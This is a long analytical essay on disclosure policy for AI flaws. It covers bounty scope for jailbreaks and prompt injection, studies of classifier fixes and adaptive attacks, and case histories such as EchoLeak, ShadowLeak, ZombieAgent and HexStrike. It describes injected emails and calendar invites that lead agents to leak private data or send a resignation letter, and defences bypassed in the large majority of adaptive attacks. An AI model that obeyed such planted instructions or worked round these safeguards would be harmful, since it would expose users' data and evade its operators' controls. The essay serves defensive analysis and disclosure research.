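The researchers divided what those 48 vendors wrote about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two researchers independently coded a random sample of 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One researcher then coded the rest.

The study's percentages for particular problems are based only on the cases where a policy explicitly put the problem in or out of scope, and there are far fewer than 264 of these.

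| Problem | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's introduction gives 17 per cent for hallucination, but one mention in seven is 14 per cent. The 27 per cent for jailbreaking is three mentions out of 11, so at most 11 of the 264 vendors had taken a written position. If one more vendor had changed its position, the share would have risen to 36 per cent. Vendors that mention jailbreaks mostly exclude them, but the figures don't show how the other 250 or so would handle a jailbreak report.

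Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI problems of all kinds. Eight vendors wanted evidence of real impact, seven considered the behaviour normal for a model, five cited poor reproducibility and four thought the risk was low. Only two argued that they couldn't patch the problem, although that claim is central to Bargury's case for publishing injections openly.

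The study sorts the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors (17 per cent) explain how to report AI problems, though some only list what they accept or give a separate address for unpaid reports. The 115 "silent" vendors (44 per cent) haven't updated their policies for AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors (39 per cent) either refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

The labels "proactive", "restrictive" and "silent" can mislead anyone interested in jailbreaks. Google is among the nine most supportive vendors in the proactive group, even though it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI counts as proactive because it offers a different form. Only seven of the restrictive vendors refuse AI reports outright. Silent vendors may still act on a report, as Cursor did when it patched an injection that let an attacker run code.

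Most vendors' reporting policies also exclude many of the harms that reach the news. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 incidents in a public database to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database depends heavily on press coverage, and a chatbot can produce misinformation without a jailbreak, so these figures don't measure the harm jailbreaks do. The researchers recommend a dedicated reporting channel and monitoring of trends, and don't argue that vendors should add these problems to their bounties. Developers who exclude jailbreaks say they want something similar.

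### Judging an attack by its result

One reply to developers is the outcome-based view that Piao and colleagues describe, in which a flaw is a vulnerability if it lets someone break a security property, whatever the type of attack. Suppose one attacker types commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a shop's search box and gets a list of customers' addresses. Another sends the shop's AI assistant an email containing hidden text, and the assistant sends back the same list. Both attacks expose the same data, so the shop should treat both as breaches.

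Vendors already define some AI flaws by the security goal at stake, and they accept those flaws most consistently. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same reward scale as for other bugs.

The outcome-based view easily covers indirect injection, because the victim is a customer and the company can identify what the attacker took. Google's March 2025 rules accepted injections that victims couldn't see and that changed their accounts. Its position since then is less clear. That October, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a new AI bounty programme in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed both prompt injections and jailbreaks among the programme's exclusions. xAI sorts reports by technique and sends both injections and jailbreaks to its safety team, even though an injection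 might expose another user's data.

Jailbreaks are harder to judge by outcome. Microsoft (2024) tried, arguing that a jailbreak's severity depends entirely on its consequences. It considers the harm limited if only one user sees the content, and more serious if other people can see it or if the system carries out automated actions. This test works for an offensive joke but not for ransomware, which Microsoft lists among the things a jailbroken model might generate. Even if only the attacker sees the code, a hospital attacked with it could lose its records.

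Bounty programmes mainly protect a company's customers and staff. xAI's programme excludes vulnerabilities that "do not impact xAI users or employees", and someone poisoned with the help of a jailbroken chatbot may well be neither. A customer harmed by an indirect injection can complain to the developer or leave, whereas the victims of a jailbreak may never learn that a model was involved.

The outcome-based view could cover such cases if a developer treated its ban on weapons help as a security rule, because a jailbreaker would then have obtained something that no user was authorised to have. However, a stolen address list is a loss as soon as it leaves the shop, whereas the harm from a jailbreak depends on whether the answer is correct, whether it was available elsewhere and what the user does with it. This difference is a good reason to grade most jailbreaks as minor, but not to treat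 working instructions for a nerve agent as a content complaint.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes a middle position in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). It counts a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if the flaw is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon help malicious actors do harm they would otherwise find difficult, and has a specific, feasible fix. Universal jailbreaks and some safeguard weaknesses related to cyberattacks or biology fall into this category. Transluce generally reports these to the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It classes most other bad behaviour, such as flattery or hate speech, as "behavioral flaws" and decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice.

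Transluce's test requires a fix. If OpenAI is right that nobody can fix jailbreaks directly, a universal jailbreak would fail that test, even though the lack of a fix makes it more dangerous. Elsewhere in the policy, Transluce partly addresses this by allowing itself to withhold dangerous details, especially when a developer can't patch the system.

### After pressing the feedback button

Companies have sensible reasons to send jailbreaks to a different team. The people who retrain a model or build its classifiers may not be the people who patch its servers, and OpenAI says its separate form lets researchers use the reports to improve the model. OpenAI also extends its safe harbour to research on model issues that follows its policy, so a finder can have legal protection without being eligible for a bounty. Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models from its general disclosure policy,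 but it invites jailbreak reports at a safety address and pays for some universal jailbreaks through its private programme.

Feedback channels can be much less useful to the finder than a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the ones in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. A second form is for content that breaks the law in the user's country, and Google warns that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action. Neither channel lets the user explain how the jailbreak works, so Google would receive an example of a bad answer but not the technique behind it, which its engineers would need to prevent similar answers.

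In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent his report to xAI's safety address, as the company's bounty programme terms direct for model issues. He says he received only the automated reply, although xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously."

xAI may have read the unanswered email and fixed the jailbreak, but without a reply, the finder can't tell whether to wait, write again or warn someone else. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but its policy is unclear on whether this includes jailbreaks sent to the safety address.

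Excluding jailbreaks also gives a developer less influence over when the finder publishes. Google rewards only finders who give it time for a fix, but someone who can't earn a reward has no reward to lose by publishing early. Project Zero publishes at once when a vendor denies that a bug is a security problem, and a jailbreaker could reasonably do the same with a prompt that makes a chatbot swear. But publishing a prompt that gets instructions for a chemical weapon would endanger people who had no part in the developer's decision to exclude jailbreaks.

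## Whether a reported flaw can be fixed

An embargo is useful only if the developer can use the time to address the flaw. Bargury thinks developers can't do this for prompt injections, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think they can usually block a reported jailbreak. Real cases support both positions, partly because what counts as "fixed" depends on which part of the product the developer changed.

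### Three places to stop an attack

Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing an assistant to forward a private message. The developer could train the model to ignore instructions in emails. It could also add a safety classifier to catch the email before the model reads it, or to catch a suspicious reply afterwards. Or the developer could change the surrounding software, the ordinary code that controls which files the assistant may open and where it may send data, for instance by requiring the user's approval before mail goes to a new address.

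Models and classifiers learn from examples, so rewording an attack may change the result from either. Code that checks an address against a list gives the same answer however persuasive the email is, so the software is the best place to look for a lasting fix, provided the code checks the right thing.

Jailbreaks leave the developer fewer options. When a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the answer itself is harmful, and the software is meant to show users the chatbot's answers. The developer can suspend the user's account or limit its most capable models to vetted customers. Otherwise, it has to retrain the model or improve the classifier.

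### Retraining the model

On 3 May 2022, Preamble, a company that sells security software for AI, privately told OpenAI about the weakness now known as prompt injection. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says the weakness had no quick or easy fix in OpenAI's model GPT-3. It was still there months later, when other researchers found it and their discovery went viral on Twitter. This account is Preamble's own, and the company benefits from having been first. If the account is right, the weakness remained unfixed after months of secrecy, and companies building products on GPT-3 in the meantime lost a chance to design them more cautiously.

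Four years later there is still no complete fix. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by telling the database which part of a query is the user's text, so that the database never runs that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent setting, because nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Developers can train it to favour one over the other, but David C thinks it "very possible" that they will never stop prompt injection as completely as they stopped SQL injection.

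OpenAI reached much the same view two weeks later. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares injections with online scams and concludes that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user, and the post describes how OpenAI fixes that agent in practice.

OpenAI trained a second language model to attack the agent in Atlas, rewarding it for attacks that succeeded. The attacking model wrote an injection and tried it in a simulator, which returned a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It revised the injection and tried again several times. In one resulting attack, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but an injection in one of the user's emails made it send a resignation letter to the user's boss instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of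 the agent to resist such attacks and released it to everyone using Atlas.

This kind of fix makes one family of attacks less likely to work, and the next family requires another round of training. OpenAI expects repeated training to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. That is plausible, especially since the attacking model has access to the agent's private reasoning and outsiders don't. But the post doesn't give attack success rates before and after the update, or show how long earlier updates remained effective.

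A scam that fools one person may not fool the next, but everyone using Atlas has the same agent, so an injection that works reliably for its finder will probably work on many other people until OpenAI updates the agent. Keeping the injection secret for a few weeks can therefore protect a lot of users, even if the update doesn't stop such attacks for long.

### Teaching a classifier from one example

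Developers can update a classifier without retraining the model it protects. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer could learn from a handful of reported jailbreaks. They assumed that the developer had seen only a few successful prompts from each of six known jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote variations on each prompt, keeping its style but changing the harmful request. The team used up to 1,000 variations per strategy, and harmless messages, to train a classifier that checks each user's message before it reaches the model.

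With one example of each strategy, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the classifier hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Much of this reduction came from the variations. Attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on average without them, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the team used them all. The classifier rejected only slightly more harmless messages than before.

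These results support reporting privately, because a developer could use a single working prompt to block many others. They also show why the developer needs the prompt itself, not just a description.

An attacker who keeps trying can still succeed after a fifteenfold reduction in the success rate. If an altered jailbreak used to work 30 per cent of the time (an invented figure), it would now work 2 per cent of the time, and someone who made 100 independent attempts would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

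Peng and colleagues tested the classifier on fixed sets of attacks, so no attacker could study the updated version and design a prompt to beat it. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the updates worked might do so. They also warn that quick updates may not be enough when a single answer can cause serious harm. A private report helps in such cases because, if the finder is honest and the prompt stays secret, the developer can update the classifier before anyone uses the jailbreak to get a dangerous answer.

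### When the attacker can adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations ran a harder test on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. Some added protective instructions to the prompt, while others trained the model on known attacks, used a separate detector, or ran a hidden check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

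Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Their programs proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to write better prompts. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

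Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96 per cent of the adapted ones. Three of four detectors failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent. MELON, which relies on a hidden check, failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95 per cent against one with full details. Keeping MELON secret would have helped, but not nearly enough to make it safe.

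On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants together beat every case. Their result drew on the ideas of 500 people, which one attacker working alone doesn't have.

The two studies are compatible. Developers can quickly train a classifier to detect a reported kind of jailbreak, and a determined attacker can then find a kind it misses. A developer who says a reported prompt no longer works may therefore be right without having made its users much safer.

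Fixes may still be worthwhile despite these results. Nasr and colleagues say they tested only whether someone with ample resources could break each defence, not how hard it was to break. Their search also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which users of a commercial chatbot wouldn't normally see. They consider detectors useful against less skilled attackers, though combining several didn't stop their own attacks. A fix that lengthens an attack from an afternoon to a month would fail their test but still protect many people.

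OpenAI has since become more sceptical of filtering. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, published in March 2026, argues that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss well-developed injections. These now read like ordinary business email, so recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI recommends designing the system so that an attack does limited damage even when the model follows the injected instructions. The NCSC's David C similarly tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and recommends fixed limits on what the system can do.

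### EchoLeak and the value of a quiet fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and company files. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal information by sending an employee one email. The leak happened when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to read the email, even if they never clicked on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three protections: a classifier for prompt injections, a filter that removed links from Copilot's answers, and a rule limiting which websites those answers could contact.

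Aim Labs reported the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, privately. Microsoft began work on a remedy by April, fixed its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs published its research. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

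Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. Nobody can be sure of that, because attackers might not have found the flaw anyway. But the embargo served its purpose, since it gave the vendor time to close the route for every customer at once before the details were published.

The fix also seems to have done more than block one email. Reddy and Gujral mention a reported option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. When it is on, a stranger's email can't influence the answer, but Copilot also can't help with that email. Another change strips certain links and images from incoming messages, but this filter may have gaps.

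Microsoft had already fixed a similar leak in the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack, found in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot collect private data from the inbox and put it in a link. The data escaped only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Labs found a way to get data out without a click. Each report made the product safer, but fixing one way to leak data left others open.

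### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and a fix that didn't last

The security company Radware found a comparable flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web and reads connected accounts to write reports. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent send out private information from the user's Gmail inbox. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer had little chance of noticing the leak on its own network.

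Radware reported this flaw, ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles reports for OpenAI. According to Radware's timeline, reproduced in Security Affairs' *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware. OpenAI marked it resolved on 3 September, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*. Radware (2025) announced the flaw on 18 September. Radware confirmed that the attack no longer worked, but told SecurityWeek that it believed a "fairly large threat surface" remained.

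Eight days after the announcement, Zvika Babo of Radware reported a new attack, ZombieAgent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI had responded to ShadowLeak by restricting how ChatGPT could open web addresses, and Babo found a way to leak data while obeying the restriction. The attack could also persist, so that ChatGPT kept leaking a user's later conversations.

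According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and passed it to OpenAI on 30 September. On 28 October, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again because Radware had asked for an update. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published on 8 January 2026.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Made public | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Three to five months |
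| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | About seven weeks |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 81 days |

Although all three flaws were in hosted services, each took at least a month to fix. A 30-day deadline, like the one Project Zero plans for 2028, would have made all three public before they were fixed, unless it had made the vendors work faster. A 90-day deadline would have been long enough for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, but for EchoLeak it would have expired by 1 May at the latest.

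Babo got around OpenAI's protection against ShadowLeak within eight weeks, about as long as OpenAI had taken to build it. He already knew the original attack well, so a criminal starting from nothing might have needed longer. The fix restricted what the agent could do, which is supposed to be more dependable than training or filtering, but it blocked only one way of sending data out. The agent could still read emails from strangers, see private data and contact outside websites in the same session.

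Blocking outside websites wouldn't always be enough either. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw that Miggo Security had found in Google's Gemini. Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation caused Gemini to write the user's private meetings into a new calendar event. In many companies' settings, the attacker could see that event. Google addressed the flaw after a private report. The article also quotes Praetorian, another security firm, which warns that any field, log or file a model can write to may become a way to leak data.

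### Patches that point to the next flaw

Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, went through several rounds of reporting and patching with Anthropic. He tested Claude Code Action, which lets Anthropic's coding agent respond automatically to bug reports and proposed changes in a software project. With its default settings, the agent leaked secrets from Anthropic's own project. Meged reported the flaw, Anthropic patched it and paid him, and he found another way in.

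*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, July 2026) explains that each patch changed what counted as safe and "told us exactly where to look next". By the last round, the attack was extracting secrets without contacting an outside server, writing a file or leaving a log entry.

Meged blames the way the checks combine, not careless patching. Anthropic ran dozens of checks, and each patch closed the hole he had reported. But the software approves a command that only reads a file, because it looks harmless, and a later step posts the agent's output on a public page, as it is designed to. If the file contains a secret, these steps can publish it even though each decision is reasonable on its own.

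Meged's remedy is to check again when the software uses a result, instead of relying on an earlier judgment that the command was safe. He found related problems in coding agents from Google and OpenAI. Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10 and describes the remedy as an "Update to the Trust Model". Meged prefers that to paying a bounty for each new bypass, because each payment suggests that the vendor has dealt with the problem.

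This is one researcher's account, and it doesn't give the number of rounds or the time between them. Meged also builds AI agents that test software for weaknesses, so he stands to gain commercially if people believe single patches aren't enough. But Radware's experience with ChatGPT supports his claim.

His account also complicates the case for waiting to publish until a flaw is fixed. The information an ordinary software patch reveals mostly endangers people who haven't installed it. Here the patch helped Meged find a new flaw that affected everyone, including people who had installed it. If a vendor keeps patching one hole at a time, the finder could stay silent through many patches while customers believe each one solved the problem.

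David C recommends a broader rule that might end the cycle. Under this rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model processing someone's text should have no more access than that person has. An assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't open the company's files, so persuasive wording would gain the stranger nothing. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak if Microsoft had applied it strictly. It would also stop Copilot from comparing a supplier's emailed offer with an internal budget for an employee, which is the sort of task people buy such assistants for.

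OpenAI uses a less restrictive method called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval. This leaves the agent more useful, but the protection depends on detecting the transfer and on users reading what they approve. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it doesn't report how often Safe Url misses an attack.

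David C accepts that some risk will remain whatever developers do, and advises organisations not to use a language model where they can't tolerate that risk. Organisations can follow this advice only if they know about the risk.

### Which flaws merit an embargo

A missing permission check or an open route for data is worth keeping secret until the vendor has had time to fix it. EchoLeak shows this can work, and the three timelines suggest vendors currently need closer to 90 days than 30. The finder should also check what the fix changes. If the fix stops the agent from accessing private data while reading outside text, publishing the full attack afterwards is fairly safe. If it only blocks one way of sending data out, someone may soon find another, so customers should hear about the remaining design fault when the first patch comes out.

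The general weakness that lets text hijack a model doesn't merit an embargo. OpenAI and the NCSC have said publicly that it may never go away, so there is no fix to wait for, and anyone building an agent needs to plan for it. A case like Preamble's would be harder to judge today if it involved a new and equally basic weakness. A short private warning would still be courteous and might allow some quick protections, but after that, the companies building on the model would need to know about the weakness.

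Individual prompts are the difficult cases. When an injection or a jailbreak works only because of its wording, the developer can train the model or the classifier on it, and a few weeks of secrecy gives the developer time to do so. Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that this training could block many related prompts, but results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that a capable attacker would get through again. Even a few weeks of protection justifies delaying publication of a jailbreak that gives help with weapons.

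Neither study measured how much extra work a fix makes for an attacker. A developer could measure this by updating its defences against a set of privately reported prompts, then paying skilled testers to break in again with full knowledge of the update. It would compare the hours they needed with the hours a similar team needed before the update. An embargo long enough to build the update would be well worth having if the work rose from two hours to 200, but a rise to only three hours would give the developer little reason to ask for silence about ordinary jailbreaks and injections.

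## How much publication gives attackers

Publishing an attack helps attackers only if it lets them do something they couldn't do before, or do something they already could with less time or skill. Suppose a researcher posts a prompt that gets a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails. A fraudster who found a similar prompt last month gains almost nothing. One who would have needed two days of trial and error saves that time, and one who would have given up can now send the emails. People who publish attacks tend to think of the fraudster who already had a prompt, while their critics think of the one who would have given up.

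### Who gains from a release

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early text-generating model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger trained versions in case people used them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both OpenAI and its critics had applied ideas from software security too readily.

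In their account, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether they can use it. A publication that contains everything needed for an attack helps far more people than one that also requires money, equipment or other expertise. Material written for defenders can help attackers too, since a description of a detector shows them what to avoid.

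Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders. They also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can spread. Without a good countermeasure, warning people about an attack does little to protect them.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use what is published but not skilled enough to find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". In an invented example, 1,000 people would misuse a chatbot, and 50 of them could find a certain jailbreak alone. A general description might raise that number to 200, adding 150 attackers, while the exact prompt might raise it to 950, adding 900. This is why it matters so much whether a researcher publishes the prompt or only describes it.

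Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The Brown students' argument was flawed because it overlooked the less capable ones. The students showed that two capable people could build a model without OpenAI's files, but not that the files would have been useless to people who couldn't build one.

More controversially, they reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This makes sense when nobody has published yet, because otherwise every researcher could point to the others and all of them would publish. It is harder to accept once the exact prompt is on social media, because one more copy changes little.

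### A bug and a jailbreak compared

The table applies their account to the photo viewer flaw described earlier and to a jailbreak that gets a hosted chatbot to help with weapons.

| | Bug in a photo viewer | Jailbreak for weapons help |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Some specialists could, and AI tools are adding to their number | Often, if it combines public tricks; rarely, if it took specialists months |
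| What must they do after reading about it? | Write an exploit, unless the finder published one, and get victims to open the picture | Paste the prompt, then act on the answer |
| Is there an effective fix? | Usually a complete one | Usually a partial one |
| How does the fix spread? | Each user has to install it | The developer changes its own servers; downloaded models stay as they are |

A jailbreak prompt takes almost no skill to use, which is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "script kiddie" case. Acting on the answer may take a lot of skill, especially if it involves a weapon, so publishing the prompt enables many people to get the answer but far fewer to carry out the attack. Those two groups are much closer in size for phishing emails or simple malicious code.

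Shevlane and Dafoe consider software patches quick to make, complete and easy to distribute. They doubt that the same would be true of fixes for AI misuse, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch.

Prompt injection is an attack on software, but it has no complete fix either, so the lock example in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is a better comparison. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from any of its ordinary keys. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective countermeasure was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. A company can likewise stop its assistant from reading outsiders' email, but it would lose much of what it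 bought the assistant for.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They relied on reasoning, not measurements, and had in mind findings such as how to build a text generator. They left out the other benefits of open research. Their account also can't be used to estimate how many people are in the Goldilocks zone for a particular attack, which is what a researcher deciding whether to post a prompt most needs to know.

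### What happened when people published software flaws

The best numbers come from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2015) compared flaws that finders revealed to everyone at once with flaws that they first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack.

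After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same for both kinds of disclosure. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that full disclosure also made defenders install protections earlier, so attackers moved on to other flaws. They present the result as a measure of the trade-off and don't conclude that private reporting is better.

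An equal number of attacks needn't mean equal harm. Firms are more likely to be unprotected against an early attack, and the alerts record attempts, not successful break-ins. Detection systems also tend to miss attacks they haven't been set up to detect, so some attacks on privately reported flaws may be missing from the data. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them. If they were quicker to go public with flaws that were easy to exploit, that ease would explain part of the difference in speed.

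Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws. Ransbotham and Mitra think attackers may deliberately target busy periods, when security staff are overloaded. If so, the effect is probably larger now than in their data, since AI systems are sending maintainers thousands of reports.

The comparison is between telling everyone and telling the vendor first, so it can't show what working exploit code adds to a written description. This limits its relevance to jailbreak prompts, which are much more like the code than the description.

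There are other reasons not to carry the result over to models. Attacks on the 960 firms ended sooner because the firms could protect themselves once they knew. A company that has bought an agent can likewise protect itself after reading about an injection, for instance by disconnecting the agent from its files, but the people a jailbreak eventually harms can't. The attacks in the study also continued for as long as they worked, whereas someone who wants one set of instructions needs a jailbreak to work only once. In that case, earlier attacks are worse even if they also end earlier.

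### HexStrike AI, from forum talk to confirmed use

HexStrike AI is a free tool that connects language models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security programs. The user states a goal, and the model chooses which programs to run and in what order. Unlike garak and PyRIT, which attack language models, HexStrike AI uses them to attack other systems. Its makers presented it as a way for security teams to test their own networks.

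On 26 August 2025 Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that many companies put between their networks and the internet. Check Point's *Partner POV HexStrike AI When LLMs Meet Zero Day Exploitation* reported that over the next 12 hours people on underground forums discussed how to use the HexStrike tool to find and attack NetScaler machines. One person, posting in Russian, claimed to have succeeded. Some people offered lists of apparently vulnerable machines for sale, saying they had used HexStrike to find them.

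Check Point, a security company, saw the discussion, the claims and the lists, but it didn't identify a victim or describe traces of HexStrike on a compromised machine. It first attributes its headline figure to criminals, who "claim" that the tool cuts exploitation from days to under 10 minutes. Later it writes in its own voice that a task of days or weeks "can now be initiated" in that time, which refers to starting an attack, not completing one. Attackers were already exploiting the most serious of the three flaws, so break-ins that week are no evidence that HexStrike worked.

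People reported the story with more certainty as it spread. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts press reports about AI into incidents and hazards. Its entry, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), classes the case as an incident in which use of the tool "directly led to realized harm", and mentions a resulting rise in attacks, which Check Point had only predicted. A measure of the harm done by public tools that relies on such entries will therefore include some boasts from forums.

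Google's threat intelligence group published better evidence in February 2026. The group investigates intrusions and can see how attackers use Gemini, the company's own model. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how APT31, a Chinese group, told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out HexStrike, to get help analysing ways to attack particular targets in the United States. APT31 was lying about being a researcher, so it may not have been trying out HexStrike either.

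The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is clearer. It describes a suspected Chinese group that used HexStrike against a Japanese technology firm and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike mapped what the group could attack and switched between scanning programs on its own. A second tool, Strix, looked for flaws and checked them. Google doesn't report whether the group breached either target.

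About nine months after the forum posts, there was good evidence that attackers had used HexStrike on real targets. How much work it saved them is still unknown. A group able to pick such targets could probably have connected a model to its scanners without help, in which case the release saved it some programming.

Less skilled criminals may have gained more. Google's November 2025 edition reported that the underground market in AI tools had matured that year, and Google (2025) thought its products were "lowering the barrier to entry". One product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a private AI built for crime. Google found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini, and several free programs, including HexStrike. Its buyers didn't need to understand HexStrike or even know that they were using it. A researcher who expects a tool to be too difficult for beginners should consider that someone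 may package it for them.

### Published injections on the open web

If publishing injections mainly helped attackers, researchers' prompts should appear on hostile websites. Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to SecurityWeek, Google first looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms.

Google's study of prompt injections on the web produced many false alarms, most of them teaching material such as research papers, blog posts and security articles about injection. The other injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, attempts to influence search results, and some malicious instructions. One kind was meant to make the visitor's AI assistant delete every file on the machine, though Google thought it unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection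 Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks "without replicating advanced" strategies from recent research.

That is some of the best evidence that publishing injections has done little harm so far. Rehberger's month of posts about coding agents had been public for about half a year when the period Google covered ended in February 2026. A search for known patterns can easily miss new attacks, but it should be fairly good at finding copies of published ones. The shortage of copies is therefore stronger evidence than the low number of attacks overall.

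But the search covered only some of the places where injections appear. Google left social media for a separate study, and an archive of public web pages contains no private email. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent all involved email, and a criminal who copied one of them would send it to a chosen victim and have no reason to put it on a public page.

Malicious injections in the archive rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, which could mean a few dozen new pages or many thousands. The security firm Forcepoint also studied injections on the web and, like Google, found no sophisticated campaigns. It did find the same templates on several unrelated sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes the firm as saying that these shared templates "suggest organized tooling". If attackers are sharing templates, one of them could read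 a published prompt and pass it on to many others.

In December 2025, according to AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a page that used 24 injection techniques at once to get past an AI system that checks advertisements. Somebody had evidently collected these techniques, and published research is an obvious source. But using 24 at once suggests that the page's author didn't know which would work, so the collection may have been less useful than it looks.

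### Jailbreaks that criminals and spies use

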